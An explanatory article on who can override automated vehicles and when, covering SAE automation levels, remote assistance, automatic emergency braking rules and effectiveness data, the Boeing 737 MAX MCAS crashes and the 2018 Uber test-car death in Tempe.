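# Automated transport and human override: who steps in, when, and with what result

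## Who controls an automated vehicle, and who can step in

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo robotaxi in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was loading children. Its software prompted a remote worker in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

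Automated transport means vehicles and road equipment that software moves or switches with little or no human help, such as cars that steer themselves, robotaxis with nobody at the wheel, and traffic signals that set their own timings. Nearly all of it allows some form of override, the power of one controller to cancel or replace another's action. Humans can override machines, and machines also commonly override humans, as when a car brakes for a driver who has not seen the queue ahead. A safety intervention is any action, by a person or a machine, that interrupts normal control to prevent or reduce harm.

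In Austin, a human reversed the vehicle's safer choice, but that does not mean driving systems should operate without human intervention. City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* reports that in October 2025 a Changan Qiyuan A07 with its driving assistance engaged failed to detect a broken-down lorry in its lane on an expressway in Jiangxi Province, China, and hit it from behind, killing a family of three.

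### A loop of sensing, deciding and acting

Engineers call automated vehicles cyber-physical systems because their software acts on the physical world through motors and measures the result through sensors. In a car, cameras and radar record the surroundings. Software identifies objects, estimates where they are heading, chooses a path, and sends commands to the steering and brakes. This loop repeats many times a second as the car moves and its surroundings change.

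A person can intervene at any point in this loop by correcting what the system has perceived ("that object is an empty bag"), replacing its decision ("take this other path"), or taking over the steering and brakes directly. The later steps all depend on perception, so even correcting it, which seems the mildest intervention, can change what the vehicle does. A one-word answer was enough to set the Austin car moving.

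An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by choosing actions and carrying them out. Driving systems, programs that decide when a traffic light turns green, and language-model agents are all AI agents. In a language-model agent, a large language model (the kind of software behind chatbots) chooses actions and carries them out through other systems. A voice assistant that can operate a car's equipment is one example.

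### The SAE levels: who must respond

Most of the vocabulary for automated cars comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard better known as J3016. SAE International is an association of engineers that writes technical standards. J3016 sorts driving automation into six levels, and the useful distinction between them for studying override is who must respond when something goes wrong.

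| Level | SAE name | Who drives while the system is on | Who must respond when something goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | The driver | The driver |
| 1 | Driver assistance | The driver, while the system handles either steering or speed | The driver, immediately |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | The driver, who supervises while the system handles steering and speed | The driver, immediately |
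| 3 | Conditional driving automation | The system | A human who stands ready, usually after an alert |
| 4 | High driving automation | The system, under limited conditions | The system |
| 5 | Full driving automation | The system, wherever a typical human could drive | The system |

Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. The system steers, brakes or accelerates, but a human must supervise it and remains responsible. From Level 3 upwards, the car has an automated driving system, which is hardware and software that performs the whole driving task while engaged, without human supervision. Automatic emergency braking has no level because it acts only briefly and doesn't change the driver's role.

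A Level 2 driver must watch the road and the system without waiting for an alarm, while a Level 3 user needs only what SAE International calls receptivity. The standard illustrates this with a fire alarm, which people notice when it rings even if they weren't watching it. That user should therefore react to a burst tyre, which anybody would feel, but need not notice that the glass has dropped out of a side mirror.

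Manufacturers assign the levels according to what they designed the system to do, and nobody measures them on the road. The levels also describe roles rather than behavior, so a Level 2 driver who ignores the road is still formally the driver. The Jiangxi driver was formally supervising the car but had taken hands off the wheel for about 13 seconds before the crash. City News Service reports that the official investigation named over-reliance on the system and distraction as the primary causes.

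Automation levels apply to individual features, not to the whole car. One vehicle may offer Level 1 cruise control, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 parking, so the person in the driver's seat may have several roles in a single trip.

Critics think the scheme invites misunderstanding. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, combined a workshop of seven experts with a review of media coverage, owners' manuals and earlier criticism. They note that people read the levels as a ladder, on which more automation is better, although the standard calls them nominal categories. They also relay an objection that bears directly on override: the six levels give little room to human intervention and so suggest an "all or nothing" choice between human and machine control. Shared control, where both act on the wheel at once, has no obvious place. And the public is plainly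 confused. Kim and colleagues cite a survey in which 92 per cent of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car, before any Level 3 car had reached the European market. Even specialists trip here: the same paper places lane keeping assistance at Level 1, whereas J3016 leaves it out of the levels as a momentary intervention. (The paper may have meant lane centring, which does steer continuously.)

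J3016 is an engineering description that imposes no requirements, but governments increasingly use its categories in their own rules. China's industry ministry announced a mandatory safety standard for automated driving in August 2026, as China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reported. According to City News Service, rules for Level 2 take effect in January 2027 and rules for Levels 3 and 4 the following July, and carmakers will bear some legal responsibility at Levels 3 and 4. A vehicle's level will then help determine who pays after a crash.

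The April 2021 edition of SAE International's taxonomy of driving automation is still current. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes a technically equivalent text, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), which it lists as due for revision, so some of the terms may change.

### What happens at the limits

Below Level 5, an automated driving system works only within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which its maker designed it. A domain can be narrow. One example in J3016 is a vehicle that may drive only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Conditions can also change during a drive. If the lane markings fade for a short stretch, the system may continue by following the car in front or a digital map, but if they stay faded,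 it has to judge for itself that its domain has ended.

Fallback is the response when the automated system fails or leaves its design conditions. At Level 3, it begins with a takeover request (a "request to intervene" in J3016), which is a signal from the vehicle for a human inside it to resume driving. The system must be able to keep driving for at least several seconds after the signal, though J3016 does not define "several". The human then either drives on or brings the car to a stop. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 28 metres per second, or nearly 140 metres during a five-second handover.

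At Levels 4 and 5, the system has to perform the fallback alone by reaching a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state for when the vehicle cannot or should not continue its trip. Ideally, the vehicle leaves the traffic lane, parks on the shoulder with its hazard lights on and calls for assistance. SAE International also accepts a stop in the current lane if the failure or the surroundings allow nothing better, although a stationary car in a live lane is itself a hazard. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) published a commentary calling the term "minimal risk condition" ambiguous, and one open dispute is whether a car that sits in the road waiting for remote help has reached one.

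Some failures are too severe for any fallback. If the computers lose all power, or a Level 3 user never responds to the takeover request, a separate function may bring the vehicle to a controlled stop wherever it is. J3016 calls this a failure mitigation strategy and distinguishes it from fallback because the automated driving system is no longer in control when it happens.

### Help from a distance

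Robotaxi companies employ people who watch over cars from an office. These people usually do not drive the cars, although the assumption that they do is common in law and among the public. In remote assistance, a distant human gives information or advice to a vehicle that continues to drive itself. In remote driving, the human directly steers, brakes and accelerates the vehicle. SAE International's examples of remote assistance include a car that cannot find a way around roadworks, for which the assistant draws a new path, and a car that has stopped for a large object, which the assistant recognises on camera as an empty bag.

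A remote driver has the authority to overrule the automated system on steering and speed, but a remote assistant does not, and the car remains responsible for detecting and avoiding whatever is in its path. This division is clear only while the car can check the assistant's advice. When the car requests help because it cannot identify what its sensors detect, it has little to check the advice against, so the advice works as a command.

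SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) lists definitions for remote support and a sharper line between Levels 3 and 4 among the main additions to J3016 in 2021. The revision also allows for a driverless Level 3 vehicle whose fallback is a person elsewhere, ready to drive it over a wireless link. In August 2026 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry body, issued a voluntary guide to training, testing and retraining remote assistants. The guide also covers the design of their screens and their well-being, and AVSC (2026) presents it as a common baseline.

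### Who can intervene, and how quickly

The times in this table are order-of-magnitude figures. Only the "several seconds" for the Level 3 user comes from J3016. The other times depend heavily on speed, place and staffing.

| Party | What the party can do | Time typically available |
|---|---|---|
| Onboard safety software | Brake, steer or block a command | Fractions of a second |
| Driver using driver assistance | Take the wheel and pedals | One or two seconds in an emergency |
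| User of a Level 3 system | Resume driving after a takeover request | Several seconds |
| Passenger in a driverless car | Request a stop | Seconds, plus the time the car needs to stop |
| Remote worker | Answer questions, propose a path, sometimes drive | Seconds to minutes |
| Police officer | Direct the vehicle or have it moved | Seconds to minutes, longer if the officer must reach the company |
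| Fleet operator | Withdraw cars, close an area, change software | Minutes to days |
| Regulator | Investigate, restrict permits, press for a recall | Days to months |

Onboard safety software is sometimes a safety checker, a simple, separately verified component that can block or replace a complex controller's commands. Engineers keep the checker simple so that they can test it thoroughly, which they cannot do for the much larger controller it checks.

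A driver's override is strongest at the lower levels of automation. Systems at Levels 1 to 3 must disengage immediately when the driver or the Level 3 user asks. At Levels 4 and 5, the system may delay disengaging, and the maker may leave out human takeover to reduce the risk of a crash. In SAE International's example, a car travelling at high speed in a tight convoy may steer out of the convoy before handing over control, since a human may be unable to drive safely with such small gaps. A passenger in a car without a steering wheel may have only an emergency stop lever, and the automated system still determines whether to pull over or stop where it is.

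Under J3016, a police officer who announces over a loudspeaker that drivers should ignore a stop sign is not driving an automated car remotely, because the officer has only changed the conditions that the car's sensors detect. A human driver must obey the officer, but an automated car can do so only if its software recognises the instruction or someone at the company passes it on.

Regulators and companies act too slowly to prevent an imminent crash, but they can change every car in a fleet. On 17 October 2025, the US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, opened an evaluation of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, Waymo notified the regulator of a recall 54 days later, on 10 December, and the recall consisted of a software update for 3,067 vehicles.

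### Two ways to get an intervention wrong

All of these parties can make two opposite errors. They can act when there is no real danger, which is a false activation, or fail to act when there is. Reducing one error tends to increase the other, because the parties detect danger only through indirect evidence, such as a radar echo for a safety system or a video picture for a remote worker. Someone must decide how much of that evidence is enough to act on.

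In an invented example, a braking system makes a million checks, 100 of which involve real danger. A sensitive setting catches 99 of the dangers and brakes wrongly in 0.1 per cent of the harmless cases, or about 1,000 times. The car therefore brakes needlessly about ten times for every time it brakes with reason. A stricter setting might cut the needless braking to 100 cases but catch only 90 of the dangers, so ten people instead of one would meet an obstacle without help from the system.

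The right threshold for intervening depends on how much harm each error would cause. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *M* the harm from missing it and *F* the harm from a false activation. If the intervention always works, it is worth making when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, that is, when *p* exceeds *F* / (*F* + *M*). If missing a danger is 99 times as bad as a false activation, the system should act when the probability of danger exceeds 1 per cent. The same car should use different thresholds in different traffic conditions. On a busy motorway, a needless hard stop may cause a rear-end collision, so *F* is higher. If a miss there is only nine times as bad as a false activation, the threshold rises to 10 per cent.

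Reaction time also matters, because a slower controller has to commit to braking earlier, on weaker evidence. Time to collision is the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car doing 72 km/h, or 20 metres per second, needs 25 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared. Software that reacts in 0.2 seconds uses another 4 metres, so it can wait until the obstacle is 29 metres away, a time to collision of 1.45 seconds. A person who takes 1.5 seconds to react must start at 55 metres, or 2.75 seconds. During the extra 1.3 seconds that the software can wait, the lorry ahead may move off or the driver may steer away, and in many of those cases the car will no longer need to brake.

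Human judgement involves the same trade-off. A remote assistant can correct a false activation by telling a car to drive over an empty bag, but can also cancel a needed intervention by telling a car to pass a loading school bus. If the company tells its assistants to approve only when they are certain, fewer cars will pass loading school buses, but more will stay stopped in the road unnecessarily.

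Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the intervener needs better evidence, such as data from a second type of sensor or a clearer picture for the remote worker. Designers can also make a mistaken first response less harmful. For example, a Level 3 car whose radar fails can slow down while it signals the human to take over. This causes little disruption if the alarm was unnecessary and gives the human more time to respond if it was not.

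## Automatic emergency braking: when the machine overrides the driver

Automatic emergency braking applies a car's brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver has not reacted enough to prevent it. The driver controls the car before and after, and the system takes over only the brakes, usually for a second or two. It does for a human driver what a safety checker does for driving software.

Nearly every new passenger vehicle in the United States now has automatic emergency braking. Twenty manufacturers have kept a voluntary promise to fit it to nearly all the vehicles up to 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) that they sell there, according to *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers.

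### From detection to full braking

The system first has to detect something ahead, using a camera, a radar or both. A radar measures distance from the time an echo takes to return, and closing speed from the shift in the echo's frequency. It works in the dark but shows shape poorly, so a steel plate on the road can return an echo much like a stopped car's. A camera distinguishes a car from a bridge more easily, but it needs light and measures distance less precisely.

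Next, software tracks each object by linking detections from successive moments, estimates its speed and direction, and predicts whether it will be in the car's path. This prediction is hardest on bends, where a guardrail on the outside of the curve lies straight ahead until the car turns.

For each object in the path, the software calculates the time to collision, assuming that neither the car nor the object changes speed or direction. That time can be alarmingly short even when the driver has seen a lorry ahead and is about to brake.

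As the time to collision falls, the system first warns the driver with a sound and a light. Many systems then brake lightly, which removes some speed and does little harm if the alarm is false. If the danger remains, they brake hard. *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020), which many countries apply, requires the hard braking to reach at least 5 metres per second squared. It also requires a warning at least 0.8 seconds before the hard braking if the car is approaching another too fast for automatic braking alone to prevent a collision. If the system cannot foresee the collision that early, it must warn the driver as soon as it detects the danger.

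With a warning of only 0.8 seconds, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react will still be moving a foot towards the pedal when the hard braking starts.

### The last moment to brake and the last moment to steer

If there are no delays, a car approaching a stationary obstacle at speed *v* and braking at a constant deceleration *a* needs a distance of *v*² / (2*a*) to stop. Dividing that distance by the speed gives the time to collision at which braking must begin, *v* / (2*a*). At 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and 8 metres per second squared, this is 1.25 seconds.

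The driver may also be able to steer around the obstacle. Moving sideways by a distance *y* at a constant sideways acceleration *b* takes √(2*y* / *b*) seconds. Moving 1.8 metres, about the width of a car, at 6 metres per second squared takes 0.77 seconds. This time does not depend on forward speed, so the last moment to steer stays the same as the car goes faster, while the last moment to brake gets earlier.

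| Speed | Last moment to brake | Last moment to steer |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 0.52 s before impact | 0.77 s before impact |
| 45 km/h | 0.78 s | 0.77 s |
| 60 km/h | 1.04 s | 0.77 s |
| 72 km/h | 1.25 s | 0.77 s |
| 100 km/h | 1.74 s | 0.77 s |

(All times assume that the car keeps its initial speed until it acts.)

The last moment to brake and the last moment to steer clear coincide at about 12 metres per second, or 45 km/h. Below that speed, the system can wait until the driver can no longer steer clear and still stop in time. To prevent the collision altogether at higher speeds, it must start braking while the driver could still swerve. At 72 km/h, it must start almost half a second before the driver's last chance to swerve. A driver who had checked the mirror and planned to change lanes late would experience the braking as a false activation.

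A system can avoid this by waiting to brake until the driver's last chance to steer around the obstacle, but braking that late makes the collision slower rather than preventing it. In the 72 km/h example, the car would begin braking 15.5 metres from the obstacle and hit it at about 44 km/h, having lost 62 per cent of its kinetic energy.

These numbers overstate drivers' ability to avoid a crash. A sideways acceleration of 6 metres per second squared is a violent swerve, which few people attempt and which is safe only if the next lane is empty. But a driver who needs to move only 0.9 metres, because the obstacle juts partway into the lane, can wait until 0.55 seconds before impact to steer. On a wet road that halves the available braking, the last moment to brake at 72 km/h comes earlier, at 2.5 seconds before impact, when the system has much weaker evidence that the driver isn't going to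 act.

### Two standards, two answers

The United Nations regulation allows automatic braking to start late enough for the driver to steer first. In its original text, the system must work at least between 10 and 60 km/h. A car with only its driver aboard must avoid a stationary car entirely at up to 42 km/h, but at 60 km/h it may still hit at 35 km/h. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared could meet all these limits between 40 and 60 km/h by starting to brake about 0.7 seconds before impact, just after the last moment to steer in the table above. The regulation therefore requires complete avoidance only at speeds where braking and steering hardly conflict.

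For pedestrians, UN Regulation No. 152 requires automatic braking between 20 and 60 km/h, and complete avoidance of a collision up to 30 km/h. These figures apply in daylight on dry roads, to a person crossing at no more than 5 km/h. The United Nations has amended the regulation since 2020. A consolidated Spanish version, the United Nations' *Reglamento n.o 152 de las Naciones Unidas* (2024), includes amendments in force from September 2023.

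The American standard is far more demanding. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 (FMVSS 127) in May 2024. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, vehicles must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph (100 km/h) and must detect pedestrians in both daylight and darkness. The brakes must also engage automatically at up to 90 mph for a vehicle ahead and 45 mph for a pedestrian, though the car need not avoid the collision at the top of those ranges.

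If the driver does nothing, a car travelling at 62 mph must start braking at least 1.74 seconds before it would hit a stationary vehicle to avoid the collision completely. That is almost a second before the last moment when the driver could steer around it. This need to brake early is the physical basis of the industry's complaint. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers, has argued in court that the 62 mph requirement is unrealistic, according to The Spokesman-Review's *NHTSA delays new car rating updates for one year at industry request*. In November 2024, its president predicted that the standard would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers", National Law Review reports.

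The complaint has some force, but a late swerve is less likely than it implies. A driver who has neither braked nor steered 1.74 seconds before hitting a stationary car at motorway speed is much more often distracted than planning to change lanes. Better evidence about the driver would ease the conflict, and some cars already have a camera that shows whether the driver is watching the road.

The two standards also handle false activations differently. Regulation 152 requires makers to minimise warnings and avoid braking when the driver would not recognise an impending collision, and to demonstrate this for a list of scenarios. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2020) summarises an adopted amendment that revised how authorities assess robustness against false activations. FMVSS 127 instead contains two track tests. The car drives over a steel plate in one and between two parked cars in the other.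 The system fails either test if it adds braking of 0.25 g or more, about 2.5 metres per second squared. A car can pass both tests and still brake for shadows, because two scenes cannot represent everything a sensor will encounter over years of driving.

### How the driver takes back control

The United Nations regulation requires that a driver be able to interrupt both the warning and the braking. The manufacturer chooses which actions do this and gives a list of them to the testers who approve the vehicle. They can include any positive action that shows the driver is aware of the emergency, such as steering, switching on the indicator or pressing the accelerator to the floor. FMVSS 127 does not prescribe such a list. In its tests, the driver releases the accelerator after the warning, so a system that lets a firm press on the pedal override the braking can still pass.

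Using the accelerator as the override carries its own risk, because the car cannot easily distinguish a startled driver who presses it by mistake from one who has judged the road to be clear.

The driver's override also comes late. If a car at 72 km/h brakes at 8 metres per second squared for no reason, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to press the accelerator, it will already have slowed to 29 km/h. The driver can still keep the car from stopping in the lane, but the sudden loss of speed has already endangered whoever is behind.

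Both standards also restrict switching the system off in advance. Regulation 152 lets makers provide an off switch, but using it must take at least two deliberate actions and be impossible above 10 km/h. The system comes back on each time the driver starts the car. Some cars also disable emergency braking when the driver turns off stability control, the function that brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2026) would require two deliberate actions for that too. FMVSS 127 forbids a control whose only purpose is to turn the system off, except in police vehicles. Developers of experimental cars have gone further than any driver could. Uber, for example, had disabled the factory emergency braking on the test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018.

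False activations matter even when they hurt nobody, according to the United Nations text, because drivers who experience enough of them will switch the system off.

### The American deadline

FMVSS 127 is in force, but no manufacturer has to comply with it yet. NHTSA amended the rule in November 2024 after petitions from the industry, but left most of it unchanged. The amended rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), sets a compliance date of 1 September 2029, with an extra year for small-volume manufacturers and for firms that finish or alter vehicles. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation challenged the standard in a federal appeals court in January 2025. The court paused the case the following month at the request of the new administration's Department of Transportation, which wanted to review the rule.

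On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed to delay both dates by two years, to September 2031 and September 2032. NHTSA titled its press release *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, and some trade outlets reported an extension. However, FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* identifies the proposal as a notice of proposed rulemaking, which does not change the deadlines until the agency issues a final rule. As of early December 2026, the legal deadline was still September 2029.

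NHTSA bases its argument for delay on its own tests. In preliminary results for model year 2025 cars, systems performed poorly at high speed and in low light, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). Manufacturers in the United States certify their own vehicles and may not sell any that fail to meet the standard, and the agency fears that some models could not be sold in 2029. It has also asked for evidence on whether unexpected braking creates significant risks, and might reconsider its requirements in response, according to SlashGear's *NHTSA Proposes A New Deadline For Mandatory Automatic Emergency Brakes*.

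Safety campaigners see the same test results as a reason to keep pressing for the standard. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which calls the delay unnecessary and finds it odd that the same department is speeding up the deployment of autonomous vehicles that rely on automatic braking. When NHTSA issued the rule, it estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year. Nearly all new cars already have some form of emergency braking, so the delay affects how well it must perform at higher speeds and at night.

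### How many crashes it prevents

The largest field studies come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and NHTSA pool their data and the non-profit MITRE analyses it. *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (PARTS, 2025) matched build records for 98 million vehicles from nine manufacturers with police crash reports from 16 states. It identified 7.7 million vehicles that had been in crashes between 2016 and 2023, and the build records showed which of them had left the factory with emergency braking.

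Crash records alone cannot show how far each car has driven, so the analysts used a method called quasi-induced exposure. They counted how often cars ran into the vehicle in front, which emergency braking should prevent, and how often another vehicle ran into them from behind, which it should not affect. The second count stands in for time spent in traffic. If *S* is the number of striking crashes and *C* the number of struck ones, the estimated reduction is

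1 − (*S* / *C* for equipped cars) ÷ (*S* / *C* for unequipped cars).

If unequipped cars struck others 100 times for every 100 times they were struck, and equipped cars did so only 51 times, the reduction would be 49 per cent. The analysts also adjusted for factors such as the driver's age, the weather, the speed limit and the model year.

Their estimate was 49 per cent. It rose from 46 per cent for model years 2015–2017 to 52 per cent for 2021–2023, a statistically significant improvement. Lighter cars benefited more, by about 4 percentage points for every 1,000 pounds (450 kg) less weight.

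A second analysis of the same data, PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), grouped crashes by the worst injury to anyone involved.

| Type of crash | Estimated reduction | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All front-to-rear crashes | 49.1% | 48.5–49.7% |
| Moderate or worse injury | 55.3% | 53.8–56.8% |
| Serious or fatal injury | 41.8% | 36.2–46.9% |

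The smaller effect on the worst crashes fits the calculation above. Many of those crashes happen at high speeds, where a system that waits for the driver to act can only make the impact less severe. The benefit was much smaller for pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles. Cars with pedestrian emergency braking had 8.5 per cent fewer injury crashes involving them, and the sample was too small to establish any effect on serious and fatal injuries.

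Every car with emergency braking in these studies also had a collision warning, so nobody can tell how many of the prevented crashes the automatic braking prevented and how many an alerted driver did. The records also show only whether a car had the system when it left the factory. If some drivers had switched it off, the benefit of a working system is probably larger than 49 per cent.

The method also assumes that emergency braking does not affect how often a car is hit from behind. But a car that brakes needlessly may well be hit from behind, and each such crash would raise the struck count and make the system look more effective than it is. PARTS defends the assumption by citing comparisons based on actual miles driven. The possible error is modest. If needless braking had raised the struck count by 5 per cent, the true reduction in striking crashes would be about 47 per cent.

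Carmakers helped to direct this research on their own products, so outside evidence is useful. An older IIHS study of police reports from 25 states between 2017 and 2020 found that emergency braking cut pickup trucks' rear-end crash rates by 43 per cent, as F&I Magazine's *Automatic Brakes Cut Crashes, Studies Say* reports. That figure is close enough to the PARTS result to make it credible.

### Braking for nothing

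There is much less evidence on false activations, because police don't write a report when a car brakes for a shadow and no collision follows. Regulators depend on complaints, which show that a problem exists but not how common it is.

In September 2025, France raised the matter at the United Nations working party on automated vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Improving AEBS Reliability* (2025), its representative described lessons from a fatal crash in Paris and said the French market surveillance authority had received hundreds of reports. The carmakers' international association replied that drivers can suppress unwanted braking with the accelerator. It also noted that a vehicle in the crash had been travelling at 140 km/h in the city, and questioned whether the braking rules were the main cause. The working party agreed to examine the data at a workshop in January 2026.

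If the reported speed of 140 km/h is correct, the French case is weak evidence about emergency braking, because almost any disturbance at that speed in a city can kill. The hundreds of reports are harder to dismiss, but they are also hard to interpret without knowing how many equipped cars French drivers own, how far they drive them and how many people with a complaint report it.

In May 2023, the American regulator NHTSA began investigating certain heavy Freightliner trucks after complaints of braking with no obstacle in the road. Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected* counts 18 such complaints and reports that some trucks stopped completely in a travel lane. The investigation was still active in late 2026. Truckers commenting on a separate plan to require automatic emergency braking on heavy vehicles described false activations from the shadow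 of an overpass and from guardrails on a curve.

The trade-off is harsher for lorries. They need more distance to stop, so their systems must start braking earlier. Their loads also vary, and the truckers' association OOIDA told a congressional committee in 2024 that a tanker full of moving liquid stops quite differently from a trailer of paper towels. A lorry stopped in a live lane is also a far worse obstacle for traffic behind it than a stopped car. The 49 per cent reduction for passenger vehicles is therefore weak evidence on whether the same thresholds would suit an 80,000-pound lorry.

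For cars, the evidence favours letting the system override the driver. Automatic braking halves rear-end crashes, and needless braking would have to cause a great many unrecorded injuries to cancel that benefit. This conclusion covers only the systems on the road up to 2023, most of which were not required to stop from 62 mph. Earlier braking under FMVSS 127 could prevent more of the worst crashes but also cause more false activations. No field study has yet measured both effects.

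### The Boeing 737 MAX: an override that pilots could not stop

A machine's override did far more damage in two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX airliner, which killed 346 people. Software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose down when the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air became too steep. It did this by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on one angle sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, that sensor gave a false high reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down when there was no danger. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS acted again about five seconds after they let go. Pulling back on the control column did not stop it. The Lion Air crew countered it more than 20 times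 before losing control. The Ethiopian crew cut the power to the stabiliser motor, as Boeing had instructed after the first crash, but they were flying too fast to move the stabiliser by hand. When they restored power, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Emergency braking can also start from a false reading, but several features limit the harm. It acts briefly and ends when the car has stopped or the obstacle has gone. The driver can interrupt it with an ordinary movement of the pedal or the wheel, and generally knows that the car can brake by itself. Many cars compare a camera with a radar before braking hard, though some rely on cameras alone, so this protection is less dependable than the others. A car can also stop, even if stopping in traffic is dangerous, while an aircraft in flight cannot. MCAS, by contrast, could repeat its command until the aircraft dived. To stop it, the pilots had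 to recognise the fault and find a separate pair of switches, and Boeing had left the system out of their manual. Boeing's redesign of MCAS adopted some of the same features as emergency braking. The software now compares both sensors, acts only once for each high reading, and never pushes harder than the pilots can counter with the control column.

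## The Uber test-car death in Tempe, 2018: braking left to a human monitor

The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, had its factory emergency braking switched off. In an emergency, its software held back hard braking and relied on the person in the driver's seat to brake, but that person was looking down.

Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue, away from any crosswalk, at 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018 when the car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h). Her death was the first recorded pedestrian death in a collision with a self-driving car.

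The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with an experimental automated driving system. Uber was aiming for Level 4, but during testing its "vehicle operators" had much the same duty as a Level 2 driver. Under company procedure, they also had to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot above the brake.

### From first detection to impact

*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the crash from the car's logs. The car carried cameras, radars and a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses.

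| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the software concluded or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects Herzberg; classified as a vehicle, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object, stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle, stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle, travelling along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object |
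| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle, stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle, travelling along the next lane to the left |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Suppression ends; alert sounds and a plan for gradual slowing starts |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Operator turns the steering wheel |

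The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had slowed slightly before the emergency because it was preparing for a right turn at the next junction, not because it was reacting to Herzberg.

The sensors detected her early enough, but the software failed to predict where she was going. It predicted an object's path from the object's earlier positions and the goal assigned to its class. The goal for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was normally to continue along that lane. An unknown object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, each either stationary or moving along the neighbouring lane.

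The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would not have assumed that she meant to cross, because she was not at a crosswalk. It could have inferred this from her movement if it had kept a consistent classification. Uber knew that people crossed mid-block there and elsewhere. Its training course used motorised dummies to prepare operators for such pedestrians, and operators told investigators that they met them routinely. The company's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

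### Why the car did not brake

Uber defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software began what Uber called action suppression. It withheld braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator received no alert when this second began.

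Uber left emergency braking to the human monitor because it feared false activations. An experimental system that detected imaginary hazards could make the car brake or swerve violently. The fear had some basis. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's cars were involved in 37 crashes and incidents while in autonomous mode, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit the test car from behind, although that count does not show how many followed a needless stop.

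If the danger remained after the second had passed, the software checked whether braking within its limits could still prevent the collision. If it could, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed. If it could not, the car sounded an alert and slowed gradually, but did not brake hard to make the impact less severe. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a supporting document, describes the operator as the "primary countermeasure" in these situations.

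The limit on how quickly braking could build up mattered more than the limit on its force. At 5 metres per second cubed, the car needed 1.4 seconds to go from no braking to its permitted maximum, and only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that even if the software had started braking at once within both limits, the car would still have hit Herzberg at more than 30 mph. The Volvo's full braking, about 0.92 g on that road, would have almost stopped it. Removing the one-second delay without relaxing the limits would therefore have helped only a little. Uber later removed the delay and quadrupled the build-up limit.

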